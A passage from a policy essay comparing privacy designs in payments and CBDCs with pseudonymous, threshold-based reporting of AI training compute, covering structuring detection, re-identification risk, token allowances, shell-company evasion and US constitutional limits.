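The lawmakers were responding to a serious attack, but they had little information about how common such misuse was. There seem to be no EU-wide figures on how many anonymous cards people use or what share of them criminals buy. It is also unclear how much the lower limit hinders criminals, because it applies to each card, and someone who needs €1,500 can buy ten cards instead of six.

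The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, keeps the €150 limit but narrows the exemption considerably. Reloadable cards no longer qualify. Supervisors may exempt other cards only if the cards pose a proven low risk, cannot be exchanged for cash or crypto-assets, and work only with the issuer or within a network of service providers. The issuer must also monitor for suspicious use. A €50 gift card for a bookshop should still qualify, but a card that works almost anywhere may not.

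### Whether low tiers shrink over time

Europe's prepaid cards support the worry that authorities will gradually restrict an anonymous tier once it exists. A single attack led to lower limits, and the next law narrowed the exemption again. But the limit had risen before it fell, and the €150 limit in 2027 is the same as in 2005. Euro-area prices have risen by about half since 2005, so €150 now buys much less, and inflation has lowered the limit's real value without anyone voting for it.

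China raised the payment and daily limits on its lowest tier, at least at first. Ledger Insights' *China promotes digital yuan privacy as CBDC trials enter second phase* gives the 2020 limits as 500 yuan a payment and 1,000 a day, compared with 2,000 and 5,000 today. The limit over longer periods may have become stricter, though. Users could spend 10,000 yuan a month in 2020, or 120,000 a year, while the yearly limit is now 50,000.

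Officials in Hong Kong and mainland China are discussing higher limits for Hong Kong users, but the HKMA has linked the higher categories to real-name verification. Users may therefore be able to spend more without gaining privacy.

Of the three anonymous tiers, only the EU's has clearly shrunk. The Sand Dollar's basic limits have apparently not changed since 2022, and the Chinese authorities left the anonymous wallet as it was while making named wallets more attractive. Three cases are too few to establish a general tendency, but the EU example shows that a legal exemption can change quickly after a shocking crime, even without good data on misuse.

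### Checking a promise not to look

Anyone with a phone can check the digital yuan's limits by trying to pay 2,001 yuan from a Category 4 wallet, and can see which documents the app asks for. Users have no way to see whether an operator later matches the phone number to a name.

Officials have promised to track user data only when they suspect someone of breaking the law, according to Tang's *China's digital yuan*, an article in the South China Morning Post. Operators have also published policies, including Bank of China's *E-CNY Wallet Personal Information Protection Policy* (2024), which commits the bank to principles such as necessity, openness and transparency. These commitments could give users grounds for complaint, but only if they found out that someone had looked at their data.

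Nijsse and Pinto compared the privacy that central banks advertise with the technical details they publish. Among the launched and pilot currencies in their review, only China's and Kazakhstan's are advertised as anonymous for small payments. They could not verify either claim, because neither central bank has published how its system works. They acknowledge that public documents cannot rule out "undisclosed protections or undisclosed surveillance".

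They recommend that central banks publish their designs and software so that outsiders can test the privacy claims. Only two of the projects they reviewed, Brazil's Drex and the American research project Project Hamilton, had made their source code public, and neither has launched. Publishing code would help, but outsiders would also need to know that the operator was running the same code, and they still could not learn from it what the police ask a phone company.

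A digital yuan user has to trust that the operator, the phone company and the police will combine their records only when the law allows it. Outsiders would have some way to check this if China regularly published how often the police ask for a wallet owner's name, but it does not seem to do so. A prepaid card bought with cash requires less trust, because the issuer never receives a name.

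## Linking divided runs without exposing who reported them

The EU's limit on anonymous prepaid cards is easy to get around because nothing connects one purchase with the next. Any size threshold has this weakness unless somebody can add up related transactions. The records needed to do this can also reveal who made the transactions, even if they contain no names. For AI training, the evidence on both points comes from theory and from data on the industry, since no authority seems to have run such a system yet.

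### Structuring in cash and in computing

A bank can catch structuring among its own customers' cash deposits, but another bank would not know about those deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the same practice in AI, where a developer divides a training run to stay below the reporting threshold. The parts may run one after another or at the same time, with one compute provider or several.

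Three deposits of $4,000 always add up to $12,000, but three training runs amount to one larger run only if they all contribute to the same model. A company that trains separate models for speech, translation and weather forecasting may use a lot of computing without ever producing a large model. A high computing total can therefore justify a closer look at a customer, but it can't establish that the customer divided a run.

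### The proposal by Seferis and Fist

The proposal builds on Heim and colleagues' point that compute providers can estimate a run's size from records they already keep. Besides billing records, providers have measurements of how fast data moves between machines, how much enters and leaves the data centre, and how much energy the machines use. Some also track how busy each chip is. Under the proposal, providers would not have to collect the customer's code or training data.

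Providers would first sort each workload into one of three groups, using three measurements: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. The groups are:

- *Training*, if the customer declares it as training or all three measurements reach set levels.
- *Potentially training*, if one or two of them do.
- *Non-training*, if none of them does.

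The level for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the sorting would discard the parts of a divided run that need to be added up. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a level of 10^24.

The next step is to add up all of one customer's workloads that could be training. The total includes workloads that ran in sequence, and also those that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, the customer is marked for inspection.

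The method also flags a customer whose combined workloads run too fast. Seferis and Fist want to set this speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a 10^26 FLOP model and a three-year period, the limit is about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. A company that served a popular chatbot from 3,000 such chips would exceed it without training anything.

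Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they think missing a dangerous run would be worse, and because few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives a limit of about 26 chips, so inspectors would have to visit a large part of the industry. An authority with a threshold that low would have to rely mainly on totals.

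A run divided among several providers is the harder case. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that they would share information about large workloads with one another or with a central regulator. The reports could identify customers to the regulator by pseudonym instead of legal name. Each provider would still know its own customers, since the proposal requires identity checks.

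The paper calls this reporting "anonymized", but in payments terminology it is pseudonymous. The paper also doesn't explain how two providers would arrive at the same identifier for the same customer, which is the problem the digital euro's register is meant to solve. Seferis and Fist consider the data exchange technically easy and think the main obstacle is political, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

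Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they do not test it on real workloads. Their "demonstration" is a series of arguments about why each kind of divided run would show up in the measurements. They point out that the workload data published by some cloud companies do not represent frontier training, so even the sorting step has no known error rate. They also admit that the method could miss training spread over sites that exchange almost no data. In their 2026 paper, they still treat such training as unproven for the largest models, based on small experiments from 2023 and 2024.

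### Five runs below a threshold

Suppose an authority requires reports on training that exceeds 10^24 FLOP. This is a tenth of the EU's current threshold, but one of the treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training above that level and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. Thresholds may also have to fall over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years.

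A company carries out five runs of 3 × 10^23 FLOP each, three with provider A and two with provider B. Each run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about nine days and cost around $410,000 at $2 per chip-hour. To make divided runs detectable, providers report every run above 10^22 FLOP to the authority. The reports omit the company's name, so the identifier they carry determines what the authority can work out.

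| Identifier on the reports | Totals the authority can calculate (FLOP) | Reaches 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| One pseudonym shared by both providers | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| A different pseudonym at each provider | 9 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 | No |
| A new random number on every report | 3 × 10^23, five times | No |

If the five reports share a pseudonym, the authority learns that one customer has used one and a half times the threshold, and can ask the providers for a name or an explanation. It cannot do this when every report carries a new number, because it then has five unremarkable records that might belong to five universities. More detail about each run's size would not show that the runs have a common owner.

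Even under a shared pseudonym, the five runs may have produced five unrelated models, which the rule does not cover. A company that trained a new model of this size every three months would reach a total of 1.2 × 10^24 within a year. The authority therefore also has to decide how far back to count, much as US banks total cash transactions by the day.

Detection of this kind requires linking records, because an authority that cannot tell whether two records have the same owner cannot add them up. Payment designs that make a person's payments fully unlinkable therefore prevent it. Tourbillon's blind signatures were meant to make shoppers' payments unlinkable. A similar scheme for compute reports would leave the authority in the position described in the table's bottom row, unless something like the ECB's vouchers capped each customer's total in advance.

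### How linked records identified card users

A shared pseudonym also puts the customer's privacy at risk, since anyone who recognises one of the five runs can attribute the other four to the same company. The best-known measurement of this risk comes from card payments.

In *Unique in the shopping mall*, De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one industrialised country. The records contained no names or account numbers. Each purchase on the same card carried the same random number, a pseudonym (MIT Media Lab, *Unique in the Shopping Mall*).

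The researchers asked how much an outsider would need to know about a person to find that person's records. Suppose the outsider knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and to a certain restaurant the next day. If only one card in the data fits both visits, it must be Scott's, and the outsider can read everything else he bought. The researchers repeated this for the people in the data, picking a few purchases at random each time and counting how often only one person matched.

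Four purchases, each described only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of people. Adding the approximate price raised the chance of singling someone out by 22% on average. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for people with high incomes as for people with low incomes.

Making the records vaguer gave limited protection. The researchers grouped the shops into areas of 350 shops each, replaced exact days with 15-day periods and rounded the prices into broad bands. Four purchases then identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten purchases still identified more than 80%.

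These figures measure how many people are unique in the data, not how many an outsider would identify in practice. The outsider must already know some of Scott's purchases and that Scott is in the data. The data also covered only some of the country's residents, so a person who looked unique might have matched someone who wasn't included.

The percentages do not apply to AI developers, who are far fewer and file far fewer reports, but a random number would play the same role. Without one, recognising Scott at the bakery would have revealed only one purchase. The authority in the example needs the same kind of number to add up the five runs.

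### How many developers could have made a large run

The study covered 1.1 million card users, while the 33 published models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 came from only 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The number of models has probably risen a good deal since then. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

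More models do not necessarily mean more anonymity, however. If the same 12 developers produced 300 models, an anonymous report would still have only 12 possible authors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier systems are increasingly concentrated among a few organisations. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released 42 of the 95 notable models the index counts for 2025.

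There are also few places to train such models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave as companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and SpaceX as now renting some capacity to Anthropic and Google. That makes at least six providers at the frontier, which fits the assumption of fewer than ten.

The assumption looks weaker at 10^25 FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s about a month. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about 5 million for everyone else, enough in principle for nearly 500 clusters of 10,000 chips. Much of this capacity is surely scattered or in use elsewhere, but more than ten providers could probably host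 a run of this size.

The published models may also understate the number of possible customers. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, a little over a third of the world total. Some users outside those labs could afford a $14 million training run and might never publish the result.

### Guessing the customer from size, date and place

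Nobody seems to have measured how often a compute report that omits the customer's name would still reveal who the customer is. Public data allow a rough estimate for published models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A run's size alone does little to identify its developer, because outsiders know the size of most models only roughly. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If a report gave a run's size as 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and every public estimate were accurate to within a factor of three, the report could match 17 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's list gives a figure. Those 17 models come from nine developers. Size is more identifying at the top of the range, where only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

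The date narrows the choice. The 33 models appeared over a little more than two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, an average of just over one a month. Models are released some time after training, so someone trying to match the report might consider everything released in the six months after the date, or about seven models. If two-thirds of those also fit the size, four or five would be left.

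The location would often distinguish between them, depending on how exact it is. "United States" would rule out little. The name of a data centre might be enough by itself, because Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits, and the main tenants of some are already public knowledge. The largest site it lists, at New Carlisle, is publicly tied to Anthropic and Amazon, so Amazon would conceal very little by replacing Anthropic's name with a pseudonym in a report about it.

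On these figures, size and date would usually leave a short list, and the exact site would usually reduce it to one name. This estimate assumes that the model is eventually published. A run that a company abandoned or kept for internal use would have no release to match, though the site could still reveal the customer. Matching may also become harder for outsiders as developers disclose less. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the training details of several of their largest models.

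Companies that train on their own chips are even easier to identify. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mainly use their parent companies' hardware. Heim and colleagues want reporting rules to cover such in-house computing, so that companies can't avoid the rules by using their own hardware. But if Meta reported a large run in its own data centre, everyone would know whose run it was.

The threshold also affects privacy. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, according to Bertuzzi, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. A higher threshold would exempt many developers from reporting, but those still covered would be easier to identify because fewer others would be reporting.

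### Whether pseudonyms protect smaller customers better

Supporters of pseudonymous reports can reply that the reports should be judged on runs below the frontier, which many more developers could have carried out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were known above 10^25. The count probably missed a larger share of the smaller models, which often go unpublished or attract little notice. A run like those in the worked example costs about as much as a house in an expensive city, so many companies and some university groups could afford one.

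This reply is correct, but it means that pseudonyms may protect customers least when their runs are largest, and those are the runs the authority most wants to know about. A company training a small model to read X-rays could get real protection from a curious official or a leak of the reports. Some people will see this as the right result, since the aim was to identify only a few customers.

Linking the reports weakens the protection, but the authority has to link small runs to find divided ones. Suppose 100 companies could have carried out any one of the five runs. Each report gives a month and a region, and a third of the companies were training something in that region that month. One report then leaves about 33 candidates. If the months and regions were independent, five linked reports would leave the real customer and, on average, fewer than one other company (99 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 0.4).

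An authority could reduce this risk by asking for less information. To add up a customer's runs, it needs a pseudonym, an amount of computing and rough dates, but not the location of the data centre. The card study suggests that vaguer reports would help customers who file only a few, but would do much less for those who file ten or more. The authority could also stop linking a customer's reports after three years, since Seferis and Fist regard a divided run as harmless if it takes that long or longer.

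## Which design choices carry over to training runs

Linking reports helps an authority find divided runs, but it also makes customers easier to identify. Payment designers have dealt with a similar conflict, and six of their choices might work for compute reporting: a capped anonymous allowance, separation of the party that knows names from the party that keeps records, blind issuance, anonymity for the buyer only, monitoring by totals, and a private channel with a physical limit. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two fields' privacy designs, so this one is the author's own.

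### A quarterly allowance of unnamed computing

The ECB's vouchers let each person spend a limited amount every period without the anti-money-laundering authority seeing the payments. The equivalent in computing would let each customer do a limited amount of training every quarter without the regulator learning the customer's name. The regulator could then cap a customer's total without linking one run to the next.

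Suppose the allowance is 10^24 FLOP. A chip running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so the allowance covers roughly 320 chips for the quarter, which would cost about $1.4 million to rent. A registrar checks a robotics company's identity and gives it 100 digital tokens, each good for 10^22 FLOP until the quarter ends. Before each run, the company gives tokens to the compute provider, which passes them to the regulator. The regulator crosses them off so that nobody can use them again.

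| Run | Tokens needed | Tokens available | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^23 FLOP at provider A | 40 | 100 | 40 used tokens, no name |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP at provider B | 20 | 60 | 20 used tokens, no name |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP at provider B | 50 | 40 | The company's name and the run's size and dates |

The company has used 6 × 10^23 FLOP without the regulator learning its name. Its third run needs more tokens than it has left, so provider B reports the run. Provider B can work out that the company has used more than 30 tokens elsewhere, which could be useful information to a rival of provider A.

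The report should cover the whole run. In the ECB's prototype, Alice could use her last vouchers on part of a payment and send the rest for checking. If the company could split a run the same way, the regulator would see a named run of 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the real size. The company should also have to declare any earlier runs that went into the same model. If the third run continued the first two, training the model took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in all.

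This allowance would also catch the company that divided its training into five runs of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, provided they all fell in one quarter. The first three runs would use 90 tokens, leaving 10, and the fourth would need 30.

A company could still get around a quarterly cap by splitting a run across quarters. With about 4,100 chips, it could use one quarter's allowance in the last week of March and the next quarter's in the first week of April, completing a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP without being named. If it kept carrying a partly trained model from quarter to quarter, it could reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in two and a half years.

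The slow route, spreading a run over many quarterly allowances, may not matter much. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months, and say that training typically takes about 100 days. Over 18 months, six quarterly allowances would total only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Seferis and Fist would regard a 10^25 FLOP run as harmless if it took more than three years, but to make it take that long, the regulator would have to cut the quarterly allowance to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

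### The problem of subsidiaries

An allowance per person works because people cannot duplicate themselves, but a developer can register another company for a few hundred dollars. With ten subsidiaries, it would have ten allowances, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in a single quarter without the regulator learning its name. The registration fees would be trivial compared with the $14 million for the chips.

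Payment systems have a milder version of this problem, since a launderer can pay 200 people for the use of their accounts. But the launderer has to find those people, and any of them might go to the police. A developer using subsidiaries faces fewer of these difficulties because their directors usually work for it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis, lists shell companies, stolen identity documents and accounts that someone else has already verified among the ways foreign customers could hide from providers' checks.

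One remedy is to give each group of companies under common control a single allowance. Regulators already require ownership checks in other settings. The US export rule of November 2026 requires data centres to look for direct and indirect owners in the countries concerned, and anti-money-laundering rules commonly require banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer. The registrar could ask similar questions before issuing tokens.

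This would defeat the simplest version of the trick, but it would also burden honest customers. A carmaker with 40 subsidiaries would have to share 320 chips among them. If the registrar used a 25% test, it would group 50 unrelated start-ups whenever one venture capital fund owned 30% of each. A majority test would spare the start-ups, but a developer could then evade it by asking friendly investors to hold 60% of each shell company.

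Investigators could look at funding and data transfers as well. A shell company with no sales still needs $1.4 million a quarter for chips, and banks keep records of where that money comes from. The shells also have to pass the model to one another. If they take turns training it, each has to upload the last one's version, and a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Providers can measure that traffic, but many innocent customers move as much data.

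Cryptography helps check how much compute a customer has used, but not whether two companies are really one, which is often a matter of judgement. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs suit rules a machine can check, such as reporting thresholds, and work less well where a rule needs legal interpretation. For example, a customer could prove that its quarterly total was below 10^24 FLOP without revealing its training runs.

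With a rule on common control, the allowance would carry over well as a way to avoid naming ordinary customers. It would be much weaker against a developer willing to set up companies that look independent, so a regulator worried about such developers would still need some access to the providers' records.

### Separating names from records

In the planned digital euro, a person's payment provider knows their name, while the central banks settle payments between pseudonyms. A compute version would need few changes, because compute providers already know who their customers are and how much compute they use. Seferis and Fist's pseudonymous reports would provide most of what this version needs, but they still need an identifier that every provider shares.

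The registrar could give each company a code by running its registration number through a formula with a secret key. The registrar would then have the companies' names and the regulator would have their usage records, but neither would have both.

Somebody has to be able to join the two when a customer passes the threshold. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) compares ways of doing this in a different setting, where people's names are revealed only if enough of them sign a statement. A single custodian, such as a law firm or an ombudsperson, is easier to run, but everyone has to trust it not to alter, suppress or leak the list. The alternative is to split the power to decrypt the names among several trustees, so that none can reveal a name alone.

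For training runs, a court, a data protection authority, the regulator, an auditor and a university might each hold part of the key, and any three together could reveal a customer's name. The rules should set the conditions for disclosure in advance, as the 2026 design does. The trustees would then only have to confirm that a customer's total had passed 10^24 FLOP, rather than debate whether the customer seemed suspicious.

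Of the six choices, this one carries over most easily. It protects smaller customers from curious officials, and a thief who stole the regulator's database would get no names. It does little for the few frontier companies, whose runs are easy to recognise anyway. It also does not protect customers from the provider, which has both their names and their billing records.

### Blind issuance

A regulator could sign allowance tokens without seeing them, as Tourbillon's central bank signs coins, so that it would not recognise them later. If it instead gave the robotics company tokens numbered 1 to 100, it would recognise the 60 used tokens when the providers sent them in and know who had trained what.

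A separate registrar could issue numbered tokens and keep the numbers secret, but customers would have to trust it not to share its records with the regulator. Blind signatures remove the need for that trust. But they would not help with pseudonymous reports, which the regulator has to link.

Blind issuance also limits what the regulator can do later. If it discovered that ten registered companies were shells for one developer, it could not identify their tokens on its list. In Tourbillon, nobody else would have that information either. With training runs, compute providers would still have the ten companies' bills, and the regulator could demand them. Mistakes would therefore be easier to correct than in a payment system, but customers would get less privacy from the same cryptography.

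Customers could in principle hide their identity from the provider too. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* describes anonymous credentials, which let a person prove they are eligible for something without showing who they are. A company might use one to prove that it had passed an identity check and was not under sanctions, then rent 320 chips without giving its name.

A provider would probably not agree to serve an anonymous customer. It would want a signed contract and someone to pursue if a $1.4 million bill went unpaid, and under US export rules data centres are expected to know who owns their customers. Blind issuance therefore carries over only as a way to hide a customer's use of its allowance from the regulator.

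### Anonymity for the buyer

Tourbillon hides the payer but not the payee, which suits payment rules, which mainly concern who receives money. In a sale of computing, the payee is the compute provider. Regulators already know who the large providers are, and the source of their income is not in question. They want to know who bought the computing. Copying payer anonymity directly would hide the developer and identify only the provider, such as Amazon.

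Buyer anonymity, which hides the payer and identifies the recipient, does not carry over to training runs. The comparison works better if one follows the computing instead of the money, because the developer receives the computing and would therefore be identified. But the same rule would hide the provider, which supplies the computing, and there is little reason to do that. Although the provider's name helps outsiders guess who the customer is, a regulator could reduce that risk by keeping reports confidential and leaving out the data centre's location.

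### Monitoring by totals

Tourbillon's dashboard shows the central bank how much money is in circulation without showing who has it. A compute regulator could likewise ask each provider for quarterly totals, such as how much computing it sold for training and how many customers used more than 10^24 FLOP. The totals would show how fast training was growing and how many companies a new threshold would cover, which the regulator needs to know before setting one.

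Quarterly totals of the compute each provider supplies would do little to reveal a hidden training run. A provider with 100,000 H100s could supply about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter at the usual 40% utilisation. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 3% of that, which is about how much the total would fall if the chips sat idle for a few days.

A central bank can check its totals against the money it has issued. A regulator of training runs has no equivalent figure, because no institution issues FLOP. Counting a provider's chips would give the regulator only an upper limit on the computing the provider could have sold. It would not show whether the unreported capacity was used for a chatbot, was used for a secret training run or sat idle.

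Totals can also expose customers. If only one customer of a provider used more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider's total for customers above that level would equal that customer's usage. Statistical offices often withhold figures that cover too few companies, but a regulator that did this for frontier training might have little left to publish. Totals are worth collecting for planning, but they cannot replace reports on individual runs.

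### A private channel with a physical limit

Offline digital euro payments would leave no record of who paid whom, but people would have to meet in person, which would limit how much money they could move. The closest counterpart in computing is a machine that a company or university owns. Eight H100s owned by a university produce no rental bill for anyone to report, and they would need about 99 years to perform 10^25 operations.

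A rented version might be a sealed cluster of 64 chips with only a slow connection to the outside. It could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a quarter, so it would need more than 12 years to reach 10^25. The provider would bill the customer as usual but would not have to report anything.

The limit holds only if customers cannot combine clusters. Someone making 50 offline payments to different people has to meet each of them, but software can connect 50 clusters in different cities, which together could perform 10^25 FLOP in a quarter. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which separate servers trained models with about 500 times less communication than usual. The experiments used only four servers with eight H100s each, and the models had no more than about a billion parameters, but the results suggest that a slow connection is a weaker barrier than having to meet in person.

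A provider could allow each customer only one sealed cluster, but it and other providers would then need to recognise that customer. The physical limit therefore works as a simple exemption that saves users of small machines paperwork, but it cannot do what proximity does for offline money.

### How computing differs from money

The provider measures a training run's FLOP, and the total depends on how busy the chips were, whereas a €30 payment is €30 on everyone's records. If the robotics company booked 320 chips for a quarter, its bill would be the same at 30% utilisation as at 50%, but it would use about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 30%, which is within the allowance, and about 1.2 × 10^24 at 50%, which is above it.

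The regulator could avoid arguments by counting chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip. The allowance would then be about 690,000 H100-hours. This would be easy to check against bills, but a skilled team could do more training with it than a less skilled one. If the regulator cautiously assumed that every chip always ran at its peak speed, an allowance of 10^24 FLOP would cover only about 130 chips.

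The regulator also has to decide which computing uses up tokens. If only training did, customers would have a reason to disguise it. Seferis and Fist mention that customers could add fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot answering the public, or make it resemble a weather simulation. If all computing on AI chips used up tokens, a company with a moderately popular chatbot would exhaust its allowance without training anything.

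The size of a payment or a training run is also an imperfect guide to harm. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, reports that at least nine CBDC projects have pursued privacy for payments below a set amount, and calls this "much too rigid". Its example is a $20 payment at a petrol station, which would not interest a tax inspector but could be critical if the payer were an abduction suspect on the run.

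Small amounts of computing can matter in a similar way. Lu points out that some attacks insert a small change into an existing model, which adds little computing. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because these can be risky even when small. But a provider cannot apply such a rule from its bills, which do not show what data a customer used.

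Payment records can reveal an illness, a religion or an affair, while a record of a training run mostly reveals a company's plans, such as how large its next model is, when training began and perhaps when to expect a release. Those plans can be worth a great deal of money, but a company has no private life to protect, so a confidentiality agreement or delaying disclosure by a year may be enough. Training data can contain personal information such as medical records, but a report on chips and dates would not include that information.

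### What the US Constitution would allow

According to Lu's article in a Harvard law journal, the US government's power to make compute providers disclose what their customers do depends mostly on the kind of information involved.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Under a long-standing doctrine, it generally does not protect information that someone has voluntarily given to a third party, such as the numbers they dial, which the phone company records. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of computing a customer buys, and the provider's usage logs, much like those phone records. Customers' data and models have a better claim to protection, particularly if encrypted. The Supreme Court has given stronger protection to the contents of mobile phones and to records of their location, and Lu argues that similar reasoning should cover encrypted data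 in the cloud. Courts had not settled that question when Lu wrote.

A private company can lawfully make some searches that the government could not, unless it is acting as the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look, and several appeals courts have held that companies that choose to look are not government agents. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal similarly would have required providers to report only the foreign training runs they knew about. A law that made providers search customers' data for dangerous models would be much easier to challenge.

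The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts usually allow it to require disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks names, payment details, IP addresses, and the time and size of a training run would probably qualify. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not, because the provider would be judging something it may be unable to see. Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

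Applied to the privacy tiers for computing, Lu's distinctions suggest the following:

| Tier or duty | What the provider discloses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Run within the allowance | Used tokens | Probably lawful |
| Pseudonymous report | Identifier, computing used, dates | Probably lawful |
| Named report above the allowance | Name, payment details, computing used, dates | Probably lawful |
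| Quarterly totals | Sums of existing usage data | Probably lawful |
| Exemption for small sealed clusters | Nothing | No disclosure to challenge |
| Assessment of a model's dangers | The provider's opinion | Doubtful |
| Inspection of encrypted code or data | The customer's content | Doubtful, and worse if it needs a backdoor |

On this analysis, the Constitution would not require any of the privacy tiers. Congress could probably make providers name every large customer, so the reporting law itself would have to create any tier that lets customers go unnamed, and a later Congress could remove it. Customers' content has firmer protection, whatever the size of the run.

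The details of a rule could still cause trouble. Seferis and Fist's method uses measurements to sort workloads, which is safer than asking providers to guess what a customer intends. A rule would be safer still if providers reported only the measurements and left the regulator to draw conclusions. Checks on who owns a customer are factual, but they require providers to collect new information. Lu expects courts to be more sceptical as that burden grows.

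Lu also acknowledges that the information that is easiest to measure and report lawfully may not be the most useful for judging danger. A regulator that stays within these limits will learn who trained a large model, but will need another way to find out what the model can do.

### Naming every large customer

A regulator could avoid tokens, trustees and blind signatures by requiring providers to name every customer above a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a strong version, in which only verified and approved users could get enough computing to train frontier models. Providers would log large-scale use by name, and chips might send usage data to the authorities automatically.

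The best argument for naming developers is that it would affect few people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that identity checks limited to direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing "would impose almost no privacy burdens on consumers". So few developers train above 10^25 FLOP that outsiders could often guess whose run it was. Withholding names would therefore take the regulator some effort and hide very little.

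Companies' names are useful for more than catching offenders. Egan and Heim want the government to know which companies are at the cutting edge so that it can discuss risks with them and check whether they keep their voluntary safety commitments. It cannot do either if it knows a company only by a pseudonym.

Supporters can also point to a real failure. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which it links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The article calls for providers to verify who uses their systems and report it to federal authorities.

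That case supports identity checks more clearly than it supports a list of large customers. The customer's identity mattered, and a size threshold might have missed that customer. Amazon could have checked the university against a list of restricted customers without telling the government about anyone else. The argument from small numbers is stronger, but it depends on a high threshold, because a list starting at 10^23 FLOP would include many companies whose identities nobody could guess.

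The main privacy objection to naming is that the list could be stolen or misused. It would show who was training what, and when, across every provider. Rivals and foreign spies would want to steal it, and investors could trade on it. A government could use it to pressure a developer whose models it disliked. It could also lower the threshold quickly after a frightening incident, as the EU lowered its limits on anonymous prepaid cards after the Paris attacks.

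Defenders of naming can reply that providers already hold this information, and that tax offices and drug regulators also keep valuable company secrets. The law could restrict each report to a name, a size and rough dates, forbid other uses and require the regulator to delete old entries. These are sensible limits, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls for building information security into any measure that could expose sensitive data. But a thief who broke into the central list would get every provider's customers instead of just one provider's. Rules about use also depend on the government obeying them, which customers would find hard to check.

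At 10^25 FLOP and above, the case for naming developers is stronger, because pseudonyms would hide little and regulators have good reasons to talk to the developers. At 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, pseudonyms would hide more, and most of the companies would be listed only because a regulator was looking for a few runs that had been divided. For those companies, an allowance or a divided key would be worth the extra trouble.
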